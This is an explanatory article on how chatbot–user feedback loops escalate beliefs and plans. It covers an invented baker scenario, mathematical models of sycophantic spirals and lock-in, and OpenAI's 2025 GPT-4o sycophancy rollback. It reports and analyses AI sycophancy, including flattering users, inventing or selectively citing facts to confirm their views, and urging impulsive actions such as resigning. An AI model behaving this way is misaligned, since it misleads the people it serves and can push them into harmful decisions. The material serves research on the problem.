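# Recursive amplification: how feedback between an AI system and its user can escalate ideas and actions

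## What recursive amplification means

Recursive amplification is the repeated strengthening of an idea or course of action as it passes back and forth between an AI system, usually a chatbot, and its user. The system takes something the user wrote and returns a stronger version. That version affects what the user believes, writes or does next, which becomes the system's new input.

In an invented example, a woman bakes bread on Sundays, and three neighbours have asked to buy a loaf. She asks a chatbot whether she could sell ten loaves a week. The chatbot says yes and adds that the three requests point to unmet demand for good bread in her area. Her second message repeats this claim, which she had not made herself, and asks whether she should take a stall at the Saturday market. The chatbot suggests a name for the stall, a price and an estimate of 200 loaves a week. In her third message,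 she asks for a business plan based on the 200 loaves and mentions that she has thought of leaving her job. The chatbot writes a plan that treats 200 as the cautious estimate and describes resigning as the step that serious founders take. By her fourth message, she has resigned because of the plan and wants help applying for a loan to buy an oven. The chatbot drafts the application and cites "established local demand" in it.

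The only fact about demand in the conversation is still that three neighbours asked for a loaf. Each reply went a little further than the message before it, and she then treated that reply as settled in her next message. She introduced the market stall and the resignation, while the chatbot introduced the unmet demand, the 200 loaves and the approval. At the fourth turn, the loop also had an effect outside the conversation, because she resigned, and any further advice has to take that into account.

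### The names researchers use

"Recursive amplification" has no standard definition, and most research on the process uses other names. The closest in wording is "amplification spiral", which Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) took from people who had lived through one. *Characterizing the spiral* describes it as "a recursive, intensifying pattern of interaction" and applies the term only to delusions, meaning persistent false beliefs that a person elaborates through long exchanges with a chatbot.

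In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) hypothesize *bidirectional belief amplification*, in which a user and a chatbot each strengthen the other's expression of a belief. The title adapts *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Dohnány and colleagues apply the comparison only to the extreme case, offer simulated conversations in support of their proposal, and acknowledge that much of it is speculative. Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor, because in the classic condition a dominant partner passes an existing delusion to someone else, and a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. The two groups disagree less than they appear to, since Dohnány and colleagues use a chatbot's "belief" only as shorthand for its capacity to play the part of someone who holds one.

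A *delusional spiral* is a stretch of conversation in which a user becomes steadily more confident in a false and often outlandish belief. When Stanford University (2026) announced a study of chat transcripts, it traced such spirals to chatbots that affirm flawed beliefs and give comfort without criticism. The variant "delusional spiraling" comes from a mathematical paper by Kartik Chandra and colleagues. United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes that paper for general readers.

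*Human-AI coevolution* is a much broader term. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) defined it, in a paper of the same name, as a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. Their main examples are recommender systems, which suggest posts, products or driving routes. The recommendations influence what people choose, and companies then retrain the systems on those choices. This feedback loop runs through whole populations and need not involve any conversation.

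Most of these headings fit the baker badly. She is not clinically deluded, and her plan escalates as much as her beliefs do, which is a reason to use a broader phrase. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses "recursive amplification" in a different sense, for AI systems that speed up the research producing their own successors.

### What the chatbot brings to the loop

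A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a technical primer attached to the 2025 preprint of their article, Dohnány and colleagues explained that the model receives the entire conversation again at every turn, along with any standing instructions from the company or the user. This text is the model's *context*, and its answer depends on it. By the third turn, the context of the baker's conversation contains both the three neighbours and the 200 loaves. The layout shows which party wrote each, but nothing in it shows that there is evidence only for the neighbours.

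Many chatbots also have a memory, a store of notes or past exchanges that later sessions can draw on. Here, *context* includes whatever the program retrieves from that store. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three ways a system can adapt to a person: within the current context, by retrieving stored information about the user, and by changes to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The baker's loop needs only the current context. With memory, it could continue even if she closed the window and started a new session the next morning. If the model's parameters changed, the loop could also affect people she has never met.

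After a model is trained on text, people rate its answers, and developers adjust it towards the answers that scored well. Raters, like everyone else, tend to favour answers that agree with them. Dohnány and colleagues describe this as a source of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. They add that users typically underestimate this tendency.

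Sycophancy explains only part of what the chatbot added to the bread business. The baker had never claimed that she could sell 200 loaves, so the chatbot wasn't agreeing with her when it gave that estimate. Augustin and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from two other tendencies that may work alongside it: linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot mirrors the user's vocabulary and sentence patterns, and hyperpersonalized generation, in which it produces new material that extends the user's own ideas and history. The estimate of 200 loaves is an example of hyperpersonalized generation, and a chatbot that never flattered anybody could still have produced it. Augustin and colleagues describe the idea that the three tendencies combine to drive delusions as an untested hypothesis.

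### Four paths of influence

In 1956, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described feedback as "parts joined so that each affects the other", a definition that *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* adopts. A user and an AI system affect each other, and each also affects its own later behaviour, so there are four paths of influence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) names each path and estimates its strength in real chat logs. Its definitions concern messages that endorse a delusion, but they are easy to apply to a business plan.

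| Path | Name in Mehta and colleagues | In the baker's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | Belief mirroring | Her hope of selling bread sets the direction of the replies |
| Chatbot to user | Belief reinforcement | She takes "unmet demand" for a fact about her area |
| User to self | Belief entrenchment | Having written that she might resign, she finds it easier to do so |
| Chatbot to self | Self-consistency maintenance | The 200 loaves of one reply become the basis of the next |

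In *chatbot self-influence*, a chatbot's earlier messages affect its later ones because they stay in its context along with the user's. If the baker has second thoughts and writes a hesitant message, the model can still continue from its earlier, confident replies.

How long an influence lasts matters as well as how strong it is. Mehta and colleagues note that when the effect of one delusional message lasts until the next, the effects add up, and small biases can compound over many exchanges. When the effect fades before then, the feedback tends to weaken. A single reply about 200 loaves may have little effect after a dozen messages about flour and proving times, but the effects of three such replies in a row could add up.

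### Loop gain

When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint noise, the amplifier makes the noise louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until the room fills with a howl. If the microphone is farther away, the same noise dies out. The outcome depends on the *loop gain*, which is the size of a deviation after one full pass through the loop relative to its size before. In a conversation, the deviation might be the distance between what a user believes and what the evidence supports.

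At gain g, a deviation of size 1 has size gⁿ after n passes. After twenty passes, it grows to about 6.7 if the gain is 1.1 and shrinks to about 0.12 if the gain is 0.9. A difference in gain that would be hard to notice in any single exchange therefore determines whether an exaggeration grows or fades.

In the simplest case, the loop gain is the product of what each side does. Suppose every reply overstates the user's last message by half, a factor of 1.5. If the user takes up 60 per cent of what she reads, the loop gain is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the exaggeration fades. If she takes up 80 per cent, the gain is 1.2, and the exaggeration grows. The danger therefore depends on both the chatbot and the user. This calculation leaves out the two paths by which each side influences itself, which raise the gain when they carry an exaggeration forward. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions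 with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) models part of such a loop with an equation in which the system's next output depends on its previous output and on the user's input multiplied by a coefficient α. This coefficient measures how much the input counts towards the next output. It is not a loop gain because it leaves out the user's response.

Real loops don't follow these calculations for long, because beliefs and actions have limits. Nobody can be more than certain, and the baker can resign from her job only once. As a belief nears its limit, each pass can add less to it, and the effective gain falls to 1. The belief then stops growing, but nothing has pushed it back down, and the user may hold it at that strength for a long time. The gain also isn't fixed for a given person and product, and may change with the subject, the user's state of mind, or a remark from a friend.

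### Neighbouring cases

In recursive amplification, the system's later output depends on the user's response to its earlier output. If the baker had responded to the remark about unmet demand with doubt, the estimate of 200 loaves might never have appeared. Persuasion can be powerful without being recursive. An advertisement, or a chatbot that gives everyone the same prepared argument, may change a person's mind, but its message doesn't depend on what that person says.

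The possibility that the user would have escalated alone is harder to rule out. Mehta and colleagues describe an account in which chatbot replies have little or no causal influence, and the user's beliefs would have developed in much the same way regardless. They note that radio and television have shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. A transcript in which both parties grow more extreme is consistent with either explanation. Even when a chatbot openly encourages a user, a different reply might not have worked better, because contradicting a delusion often fails too. The baker may have spent years looking for a reason to leave her job. We would need to know what the same user would have done with different replies to tell the two explanations apart. Augustin and colleagues say that no reported case has yet established that a chatbot caused the user's delusion.

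Amplification can also do people good. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of intimate relationships with chatbots, found that the same loop intensified whatever course a user was already on. Some participants used it to understand and let go of unhealthy attachments, while others came to prefer the chatbot to human company. The chatbots pushed back and flagged worrying behaviour, but their corrections stayed within terms the user had set, so occasional disagreement from a chatbot is not enough to break a loop.

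*Outside evidence*, meaning information that neither the user's earlier messages nor the system's earlier answers have shaped, can break the loop. If the baker had taken forty loaves to one Saturday market and sold thirty-five, the sales would have supported her growing confidence, and a loop gain above 1 would have been no cause for alarm. But a reply can look like outside evidence when it isn't. Dohnány and colleagues describe a "single-person echo chamber", in which users meet their own interpretations again, amplified and with what seems to be objective confirmation. The baker counts the chatbot's "unmet demand" as a second opinion, but it is an enlarged version of her own first message, so she has in effect counted her three neighbours twice.

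### Bounded, reviewable and ungoverned loops

A loop is *ungoverned* when it has no limit and no outside evidence, and nobody reviews a record of it. An ungoverned loop doesn't necessarily escalate. With a gain of 0.9, for example, it will die out by itself.

A *bounded* loop has something that limits how far or how long it can escalate. Conversations between people usually have such a limit because the other person gets bored or annoyed, or goes to bed. Augustin and colleagues observe that a chatbot may go on elaborating a worrying line of thought indefinitely. The baker needed a limit on how far the advice could go before someone checked the number it was based on. A limit on length would not have helped her much, because she had resigned by her fourth message.

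A *reviewable* loop is one whose course is recorded so that someone outside it can examine it and intervene. A saved chat history meets only part of this definition, since no one but the user may ever read it. The history may also be incomplete, because, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* notes, users see the conversation but may not see the stored profile or the objective that guides how the system adapts to them. A service can also limit conversations without making them reviewable, for example by ending each one after an hour and keeping no log, or it can log everything and never stop anyone.

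The baker's first outside check may well come from the bank, after she has already quit her job. A loan officer might ask for three months of sales figures, which would provide outside evidence, or refuse the loan, which would set a limit.

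## Mathematical models of when a loop runs away

Several groups of researchers have modelled the loop between a user and a chatbot as a set of equations to work out when a belief grows and when it fades. The equations reduce the user and the chatbot to a few numbers, but they let a modeller change one feature of the loop, such as whether the chatbot may invent facts, while keeping everything else the same.

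### A perfect reasoner and a sycophantic bot

Chandra and colleagues built their 2026 model around a question with two possible answers, one true and one false. The user starts out undecided, with 50 per cent confidence in each. For the baker, the question might be whether the Saturday market has room for another bread stall, and we can suppose that it has none. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

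1. The user voices an opinion, which depends on what she currently believes.
2. The bot draws some data that bear on the question.
3. The bot chooses what to report.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule. She multiplies the odds of an answer by the likelihood of the reported data if that answer is right, divided by their likelihood if it is wrong.

Her new belief affects the opinion she voices in the next round, which closes the loop.

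In the third step, the bot either chooses its report to validate the opinion the user has just voiced or reports one of its data points at random. The probability that it validates her is the *sycophancy rate*, π, which ranges from 0 for an impartial bot to 1 for a bot that validates her every time. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic if the user reaches 99 per cent confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds.

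In the basic version, the user's logic is sound, and her only false premise is that the bot is impartial.

### Twelve steps to certainty

In the model, each fact about the world points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false answer with probability 2/5. If the false answer were right, these probabilities would be reversed. A fact that points to the false answer is therefore 1.5 times as likely if that answer is right, so it multiplies the user's odds on that answer by 1.5. A fact that points to the true answer divides them by 1.5, so her final odds depend only on how many more facts point one way than the other. If she starts at even odds, a surplus of 11 facts pointing to the false answer raises her odds on it to about 86 to 1, or 98.9 per cent. A surplus of 12 raises them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2 per cent, which completes the spiral.

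The user's belief can be measured in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, where independent pieces of evidence add up. Each fact then moves the user one step of the same size towards or away from the falsehood, and the catastrophe is twelve steps away.

An impartial bot reports a fact supporting the true answer in 60 per cent of rounds and the false answer in 40 per cent. On average, the user moves 0.2 steps towards the truth per round. The chance that she ever gets twelve steps further from the truth than where she started is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent.

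Now suppose that the bot draws two true facts in every round and reports whichever one supports the answer she has voiced. If that answer is false, the bot has no supporting fact only when both facts point to the truth, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the other 64 per cent of rounds, it can support the falsehood without saying anything untrue. The average movement is now 0.28 steps per round towards the falsehood, so twelve steps take about 43 rounds. A bot that may also invent facts can support her every time and needs only twelve rounds.

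The drift reverses only while she keeps voicing the false answer. If she voices the true one, the bot with two facts can support it in 84 per cent of rounds and brings her to the truth faster than an impartial bot would. A sycophantic bot amplifies whichever opinion the user voices, and in this model a few chance remarks early on can decide which opinion that is.

Most bots would be sycophantic only some fraction π of the time. For a user who keeps voicing the falsehood, the average movement towards it is −0.2 + 0.48π with a bot that selects from true facts, and −0.2 + 1.2π with one that invents them. The user therefore moves towards the falsehood on average when π exceeds about 0.42 with the first bot, or about 0.17 with the second. Below those values the user moves towards the truth on average, but sycophancy still raises the chance of becoming confident in the falsehood. With a factual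 bot at π = 0.1, a user who voiced the falsehood throughout would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of ever reaching 99 per cent confidence in it, roughly three times the chance with an impartial bot.

### Two remedies, tried in simulation

Chandra and colleagues simulated full conversations, with users whose opinions shift along the way, and tried two remedies. One restricts the bot to true facts. The other warns the user that the bot may be sycophantic, as a public campaign or a label might. They ran the simulation with neither remedy, with each alone, and with both, and in each of these four conditions they compared the rate of catastrophic spirals with the rate at π = 0.

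| | The bot may invent facts | The bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuspecting user | The highest rates; they rise with π and exceed the baseline from π = 0.1 | Lower rates, which still rise with π and exceed the baseline from π = 0.1 |
| Warned user | Much lower rates; above the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, and falling from π = 0.6 | Also lower than for unsuspecting users; above the baseline from π = 0.2 |

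When π = 1, the responses of a bot that may invent facts don't depend on which answer is true. An unsuspecting user who starts undecided is therefore as likely to become certain of the false answer as of the true one.

The warned user is harder to model because she has to reason about a bot that is reasoning about her. Chandra and colleagues built their model in four levels. The first is an impartial bot, and the second is a naive user who assumes every bot is impartial. The third is a sycophantic bot that picks its reports to please the naive user. The fourth is the warned user, who knows how such a bot works but doesn't know its sycophancy rate, π. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her estimate of π together with her belief about the question.

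Across 10,000 simulated conversations, warned users learned on average how sycophantic their bot was. They stopped giving much weight to the replies of a very sycophantic bot and stayed near 50 per cent, but they used the replies of a mostly honest one and moved towards the truth. Despite these averages, runs still went wrong more often than the baseline for values of π up to 0.5.

Moderate sycophancy is especially hard for a warned user to handle. Suppose a user knows that π is 0.5 and that the bot may invent facts. The bot's reply agrees with her with probability 0.8 if she is right and 0.7 if she is wrong, so agreement multiplies her odds of being right by only 1.14. The factor is 1.02 at π = 0.9, which makes agreement almost useless as evidence, and 1.39 at π = 0.1, close to the 1.5 for a bot with π = 0. A user who has been warned but doesn't know π has to work out how much to discount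 agreement, and a run of chance agreement from a moderately sycophantic bot looks much like honest evidence that she is right. Her risk falls again at high π because she can recognize a bot that agrees with nearly everything within a few rounds.

Sycophancy is harder to detect when the bot uses only true facts. Among warned users, a factual sycophant was even more effective at causing spirals than one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suppose that selecting facts leaves fainter statistical traces than fabricating them. They also tested a bot that makes errors regardless of the user's opinion, which separates the effect of flattery from that of unreliability. Among warned users, this bot generally caused fewer spirals than the sycophant, except when it erred in at least 80 per cent of rounds.

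Probability theory implies that someone who starts at even odds, with correct assumptions about her source, has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. The warned user knows how her bot works and is unsure only of π, so her risk, averaged over the values of π she considered possible, cannot exceed about 1 per cent, although it may be higher at some of them. This limit does not apply to the unsuspecting user. Even an ideal Bayesian can spiral in either position, but the large effects depend on the unsuspecting user's false premise about the bot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also traces the problem to a false assumption about the source: a Bayesian who takes examples chosen to fit her hypothesis for a fair sample becomes surer of it without getting any nearer to the truth.

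Real users may also respond to a warning differently from the model's warned user, who uses her suspicion to calculate exactly how much to discount what the chatbot says. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

### A threshold for the gain

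Chandra and colleagues obtained their rates by simulation and gave no formula for the point at which a loop runs away. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) derived one in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* by treating belief as a quantity, H, that moves continuously, like a ball rolling over hills and valleys. H is the log-odds of the delusional view against the objective one. It is zero when the user is undecided, positive when she leans towards the delusion, and negative when she leans towards reality.

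Two forces act on H. One is the user's own tendency to return to her usual state of mind. It depends on two rates, r₁ for how readily she slips into the delusional view unaided and r₂ for how readily she comes out of it. The other is feedback from the chatbot, with a strength a that is the product of two gains:

a = echo gain × flattery gain

The echo gain measures how strongly the chatbot reflects the user's current belief back to her, and the flattery gain measures how much she responds. So either the chatbot or the user can stop the growth, as in the simple loop of overstatement and uptake.

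When the user has no natural lean, r₁ and r₂ have the same value r, and the equation for the rate at which her belief changes is short:

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The function sinh H, the hyperbolic sine, is almost equal to H when H is small and grows exponentially when H is large. Near indecision, the equation therefore reduces to (a − 2r)H. A small lean in either direction fades if a is below 2r, returning the user to the middle, and grows if a is above 2r. The ratio of a to 2r therefore acts as the loop gain, with a critical value of 1. As the lean grows, the sinh H term catches up with aH and the belief settles.

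With r = 0.5 the threshold is a = 1. At a = 1.5, the two terms balance at H ≈ 1.62 and at H ≈ −1.62, which correspond to about 83 per cent and 17 per cent confidence in the delusion. The undecided middle is still a point of balance, but an unstable one, and the slightest lean sends the user to one side or the other. The equation gives these resting points for other values of a:

| Gain a (with r = 0.5) | Confidence in the delusion at rest | Push from evidence needed to dislodge it |
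|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | None |
| 1.5 | 83% or 17% | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 90% or 10% | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 93% or 7% | 1.63 |

Just past the threshold, the user is only fairly confident, although Ghosh and colleagues describe convictions beyond it as "unshakeable". To settle at the 99 per cent confidence that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic, she would need a gain of almost 11, compared with a threshold of 1. In this model, then, there is a wide range of gains above the threshold at which the user does not lose touch with reality.

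A user with a natural lean behaves less symmetrically. Suppose r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.4, so she would settle at 60 per cent if left alone. With a = 2.5 and no new evidence, she ends at about 95 per cent if she starts above 43 per cent, and at about 10 per cent if she starts below. Ghosh and colleagues ran the model 50 times with these values and some random noise in the evidence, starting near indecision each time, and some runs ended on the delusional side and others on the objective side. They base a test for sycophancy on this result, in which a user starts several separate conversations from a position of doubt, leans a little differently in each, and sees whether the chatbot produces conflicting evidence to match.

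The last column of the table gives the smallest push that removes the delusional resting point, so that the user's belief moves back towards reality. The push comes from a term that Ghosh and colleagues add for information the chatbot retrieves from the internet. It equals the average authenticity of the sources, μ, multiplied by the weight the user gives them, kₛ. At a = 1.5 a push of 0.33 is enough, but at a = 2.5 it must be five times as large. Evidence that would have corrected the belief early in the conversation may therefore not be enough later if the feedback has grown stronger.

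All this assumes that the chatbot retrieves its sources without regard to what the user believes. A factual sycophant picks sources that suit her, which Ghosh and colleagues represent by setting μ to −bH, where b measures how strongly the selection follows her belief. The evidence term then becomes +kₛbH, which has the same form as the feedback and adds to it. The total gain is a + kₛb, so it rises the more she trusts the citations. Even a user who is immune to flattery, with a flattery gain of 0, can cross the threshold this way. This agrees with the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, in which true but selected facts misled a user who had been warned.

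### Other people in the loop

The models described so far involve one user and one chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, connect many such users in a social network. They are among the few researchers who call the chatbot's effect on each user "recursive amplification". Every user follows the same equation as before, with an added pull towards her neighbours' beliefs. A few of the best-connected people are "teachers", who start with the same mistaken belief as everyone else but learn the truth at a steady pace and ignore the opinions around them.

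In the averaged equation, the teachers' pull is subtracted from the chatbot's gain. If the remaining gain is above the threshold, the delusional state persists for a while, until the teachers have moved far enough to pull the rest of the network out of it. Ghosh and colleagues derive a formula for when this happens, which they call the tipping time. The formula matches their simulations well on several kinds of network, and the match improves as the networks grow. It fails when conformity is very weak and on networks of tight clusters, where a person's friends are mostly friends with one another, as in many real circles of friends.

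The paper also analyses how best to use a limited budget, defined as the teachers' share of all connections multiplied by the speed at which they learn. In its analysis, the best choice is a few very well-connected teachers who learn fast, provided they start out further into the delusion than the network's tipping point. If they start out closer to the truth than that, the same formula gives a better result with more teachers who learn more slowly. The formula also doesn't match one of the illustrations. With the illustrated network's default settings, the gain is 1.0, below the 1.13 threshold for two separate resting points, so the average belief can only shift gradually and has no tipping point to cross.

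The baker's teacher might be a friend who runs a market stall and knows how few loaves people buy. The model assumes that the friend is right and that nobody can change her mind. A well-connected person who was confidently wrong would lead the network toward the wrong belief just as efficiently.

### One model, many users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a chatbot that learns from its users, unlike the chatbot in a network of this kind. Developers train a language model on people's stated preferences, the model's answers influence those preferences, and the next round of training uses the influenced preferences. The paper defines *lock-in* as a state in which one set of beliefs has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives have dwindled or vanished.

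In the model, a group of agents, human or artificial, estimates an unknown number, such as how many loaves a market can sell in a week. At every step, each agent makes a new measurement with some random error, then combines its measurements with the overall beliefs of the agents it trusts. A table called the *trust matrix* records how much each agent trusts each of the others. A value of 0 means that it ignores the other agent, 1 means that it trusts the other's belief as much as its own, and 0.1 means that it gives the other's belief a tenth of that weight.

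The problem comes from counting evidence twice. The baker did this when she took the chatbot's reply for a second opinion, although it relied on the same evidence from her three neighbours. Here the system also learns from the confidence the user gains by double counting, so the same evidence is counted again.

Whether this matters in the long run depends on the *spectral radius* of the trust matrix. This is a loop gain for the whole group, the factor by which confidence eventually multiplies at each step if it only circulates among the agents and nobody measures anything new. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the spectral radius is below 1, every agent's estimate converges on the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent has probability 0 of converging on the truth, and under a further condition this holds for all of them.

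This happens because new measurements accumulate at a steady rate, while the confidence passed between the users and the AI compounds. After 200 steps, an agent has 200 measurements. But if confidence grows by 10 per cent on each round trip from the users to the AI and back, it grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 round trips. The random errors in the first few measurements circulate too, and later measurements carry too little weight to correct them.

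For one AI system and N − 1 people who talk only to it, the condition takes a simple form. If the system trusts each person to the degree λ₁ and each person trusts the system to the degree λ₂, a false belief locks in when

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

Qiu and colleagues checked this corollary with 15 simulation runs at each of three values. At 0.9 the group's belief converged on the truth, at 1.0 it still tended toward the truth but with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run converged on a false number. With a hundred users, trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough. With a single user, the two degrees of trust must multiply to more than 1, so at least one party has to trust the other more than itself. The baker alone with her chatbot could therefore stay below the threshold while a large community with far more cautious members crossed it. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give less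 weight to each opinion as a group grows, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for millions of users.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents played by a small language model. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarized their own opinions. On one topic, opinions that started in two camps were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. The researchers then looked for a loss of diversity in records of real use.

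Qiu and colleagues' theorem and Ghosh and colleagues' equation differ on whether late evidence can correct a false belief. In the equation, confidence levels off, so strong enough evidence can always dislodge the belief. In the theorem, confidence grows without limit, so evidence arriving at a constant rate falls further and further behind. Real confidence can't compound for ever, which favours the equation on this point. Qiu and colleagues also mention forces that could work against lock-in, such as fact-checking by users and abilities that language models acquire independently of people, but leave open how these interact with the loop.

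### When sycophancy itself responds

In all of these models, the modeller sets the chatbot's sycophancy in advance. Paul Gallacher (2026) extended the model of Chandra and colleagues by letting the sycophancy vary. According to Ghosh and colleagues, his version changes the sycophancy in response to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral and can produce sycophancy that the modeller did not build in at the start.

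In a hypothetical example, a bot that may invent facts starts at π = 0.1, and each reply that pleases its user raises π by 0.02. At first, even a user who keeps voicing the false answer drifts on average towards the truth. After four pleasing replies, π is 0.18, above the threshold of about 0.17 where the drift turns towards the falsehood. From then on she gets more agreement, which pleases her and raises π further. A test on the bot's first day would have found it fairly safe.

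*Epistemic Traps* (2026) again models an otherwise rational learner with a wrong premise, but here the learner is the AI system, and the result is sycophancy. The system learns from rewards but has a mistaken model of what produces them. It always takes the action that looks best given what it has learned so far, and its actions influence what it learns next. In the long run, its behaviour depends on whether the chances of reward for its different actions are above or below one half. These thresholds disappear if the system's model of the world is correct.

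### How much rests on the assumptions

The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that Chandra and colleagues reduce complex beliefs to a binary question and real users to an idealized rational agent. The binary question is the more serious limitation for studying escalation, because the user in the model can become surer of a claim but the claim never changes. The model therefore cannot represent the chatbot's jump from three interested neighbours to 200 loaves a week, or the resignation that followed. Ghosh and colleagues' model has the same restriction. In Qiu and colleagues' model, agents estimate a number, but they only average their estimates and never propose a bigger plan.

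The idealized user is easier to defend as an assumption, because if even a flawless reasoner can spiral, then spiraling doesn't require carelessness. Very little in the model is specific to AI. Chandra and colleagues suggest applying it to "yes-men" who flatter their superiors and to adolescent friends who dwell on each other's negative thoughts until both feel worse.

Most of these models give the user no outside evidence. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the user learns about the world only from the bot. In the single-user model by Ghosh and colleagues, the evidence also comes through the chatbot, which controls where it looks. The exceptions are the network model, in which people also learn from teachers, and the model by Qiu and colleagues, in which people receive private measurements. A baker who can count unsold loaves has outside evidence that a user with a theory of physics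 and no laboratory lacks.

The parameters are also arbitrary, and some results depend on them. If each fact in the model of Chandra and colleagues pointed to the truth with probability 4/5 instead of 3/5, a factual sycophant with two facts to choose from could support the falsehood in only 36 per cent of rounds, and the average drift would never reverse. With four facts, it would reverse again. How far selected truths can mislead someone thus depends on how one-sided the evidence is and how much of it the bot can search. Both will differ between a medical question and a question about what a coincidence means. Nobody has measured the echo gain or the flattery gain of a real conversation in the units that Ghosh and colleagues use. None of these researchers fitted their equations to a record of what users and chatbots said, though Mehta and colleagues did so with a different model.

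The models prove that a spiral can arise without any false statement from the chatbot, without any error of logic by the user, and despite a warning. This refutes the claim that truthfulness alone, or a warning alone, is enough to prevent spirals. They don't show how many people are affected. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people, but the 0.1 per cent doesn't come from their model, whose rates are shares of simulated conversations. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with human participants, presents its evidence as a reason to worry less.

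Even the sycophancy rate is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50 to 70 per cent. Enders et al. (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, report a narrower measurement from SycEval, a test with mathematical and medical questions, in which models gave up a correct answer to conform to a user's mistaken belief in 14.66 per cent of cases. Neither figure is quite the model's π, which is a probability per round of conversation. If we still use them as π in the drift calculation for a user who keeps voicing a falsehood, she moves on average towards the truth at the lower rate and towards the falsehood at the higher rates, whether or not the bot invents facts.

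## Tests on chatbots without human participants

In the equations, a chatbot's sycophancy is a number that the modeller picks. Researchers can also observe it by studying how companies train chatbots and by running conversations without human participants. This work covers the chatbot's half of the loop, which is how it responds to a given message and history.

### Training on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates:

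1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers, which people or existing models have written.
2. The model writes responses to a prompt.
3. A set of reward signals rates the responses, for example on whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.
4. The developers adjust the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeat the process with other prompts.

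The weight given to each reward signal in training affects how a model behaves. In April, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the button data probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

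Feedback buttons create a separate, slow loop. If the baker presses thumbs-up under the reply that called 200 loaves a cautious estimate, her approval may affect how the next version of the chatbot responds to other people's business plans.

The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its checks before release had missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company went with the users' response. The user trial measured the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded, so it could hardly have revealed that approval was the problem. In *Sycophancy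 in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the buttons contributed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the mechanism mathematically. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and then train the chatbot to score well on it. In the idealized case, the trained chatbot gives a response with a probability proportional to

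original probability × e^(βr)

where r is the reward for that response and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false claim in 30 per cent of its responses, and agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, and the rate rises to 54 per cent. At β = 4 it reaches 76 per cent. A model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time would reach just 2.7 per cent at β = 2, so a model that firmly knows the answer is much less exposed.

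Shapira and colleagues show that training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the original model's responses, where r is the reward and β is the strength of training. With gentle training, only the average rewards matter, but with harder training, rare flattering answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh a higher average reward for corrections. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and these gaps shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration tested.

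This kind of training only amplifies a bias, so the bias must come from the ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

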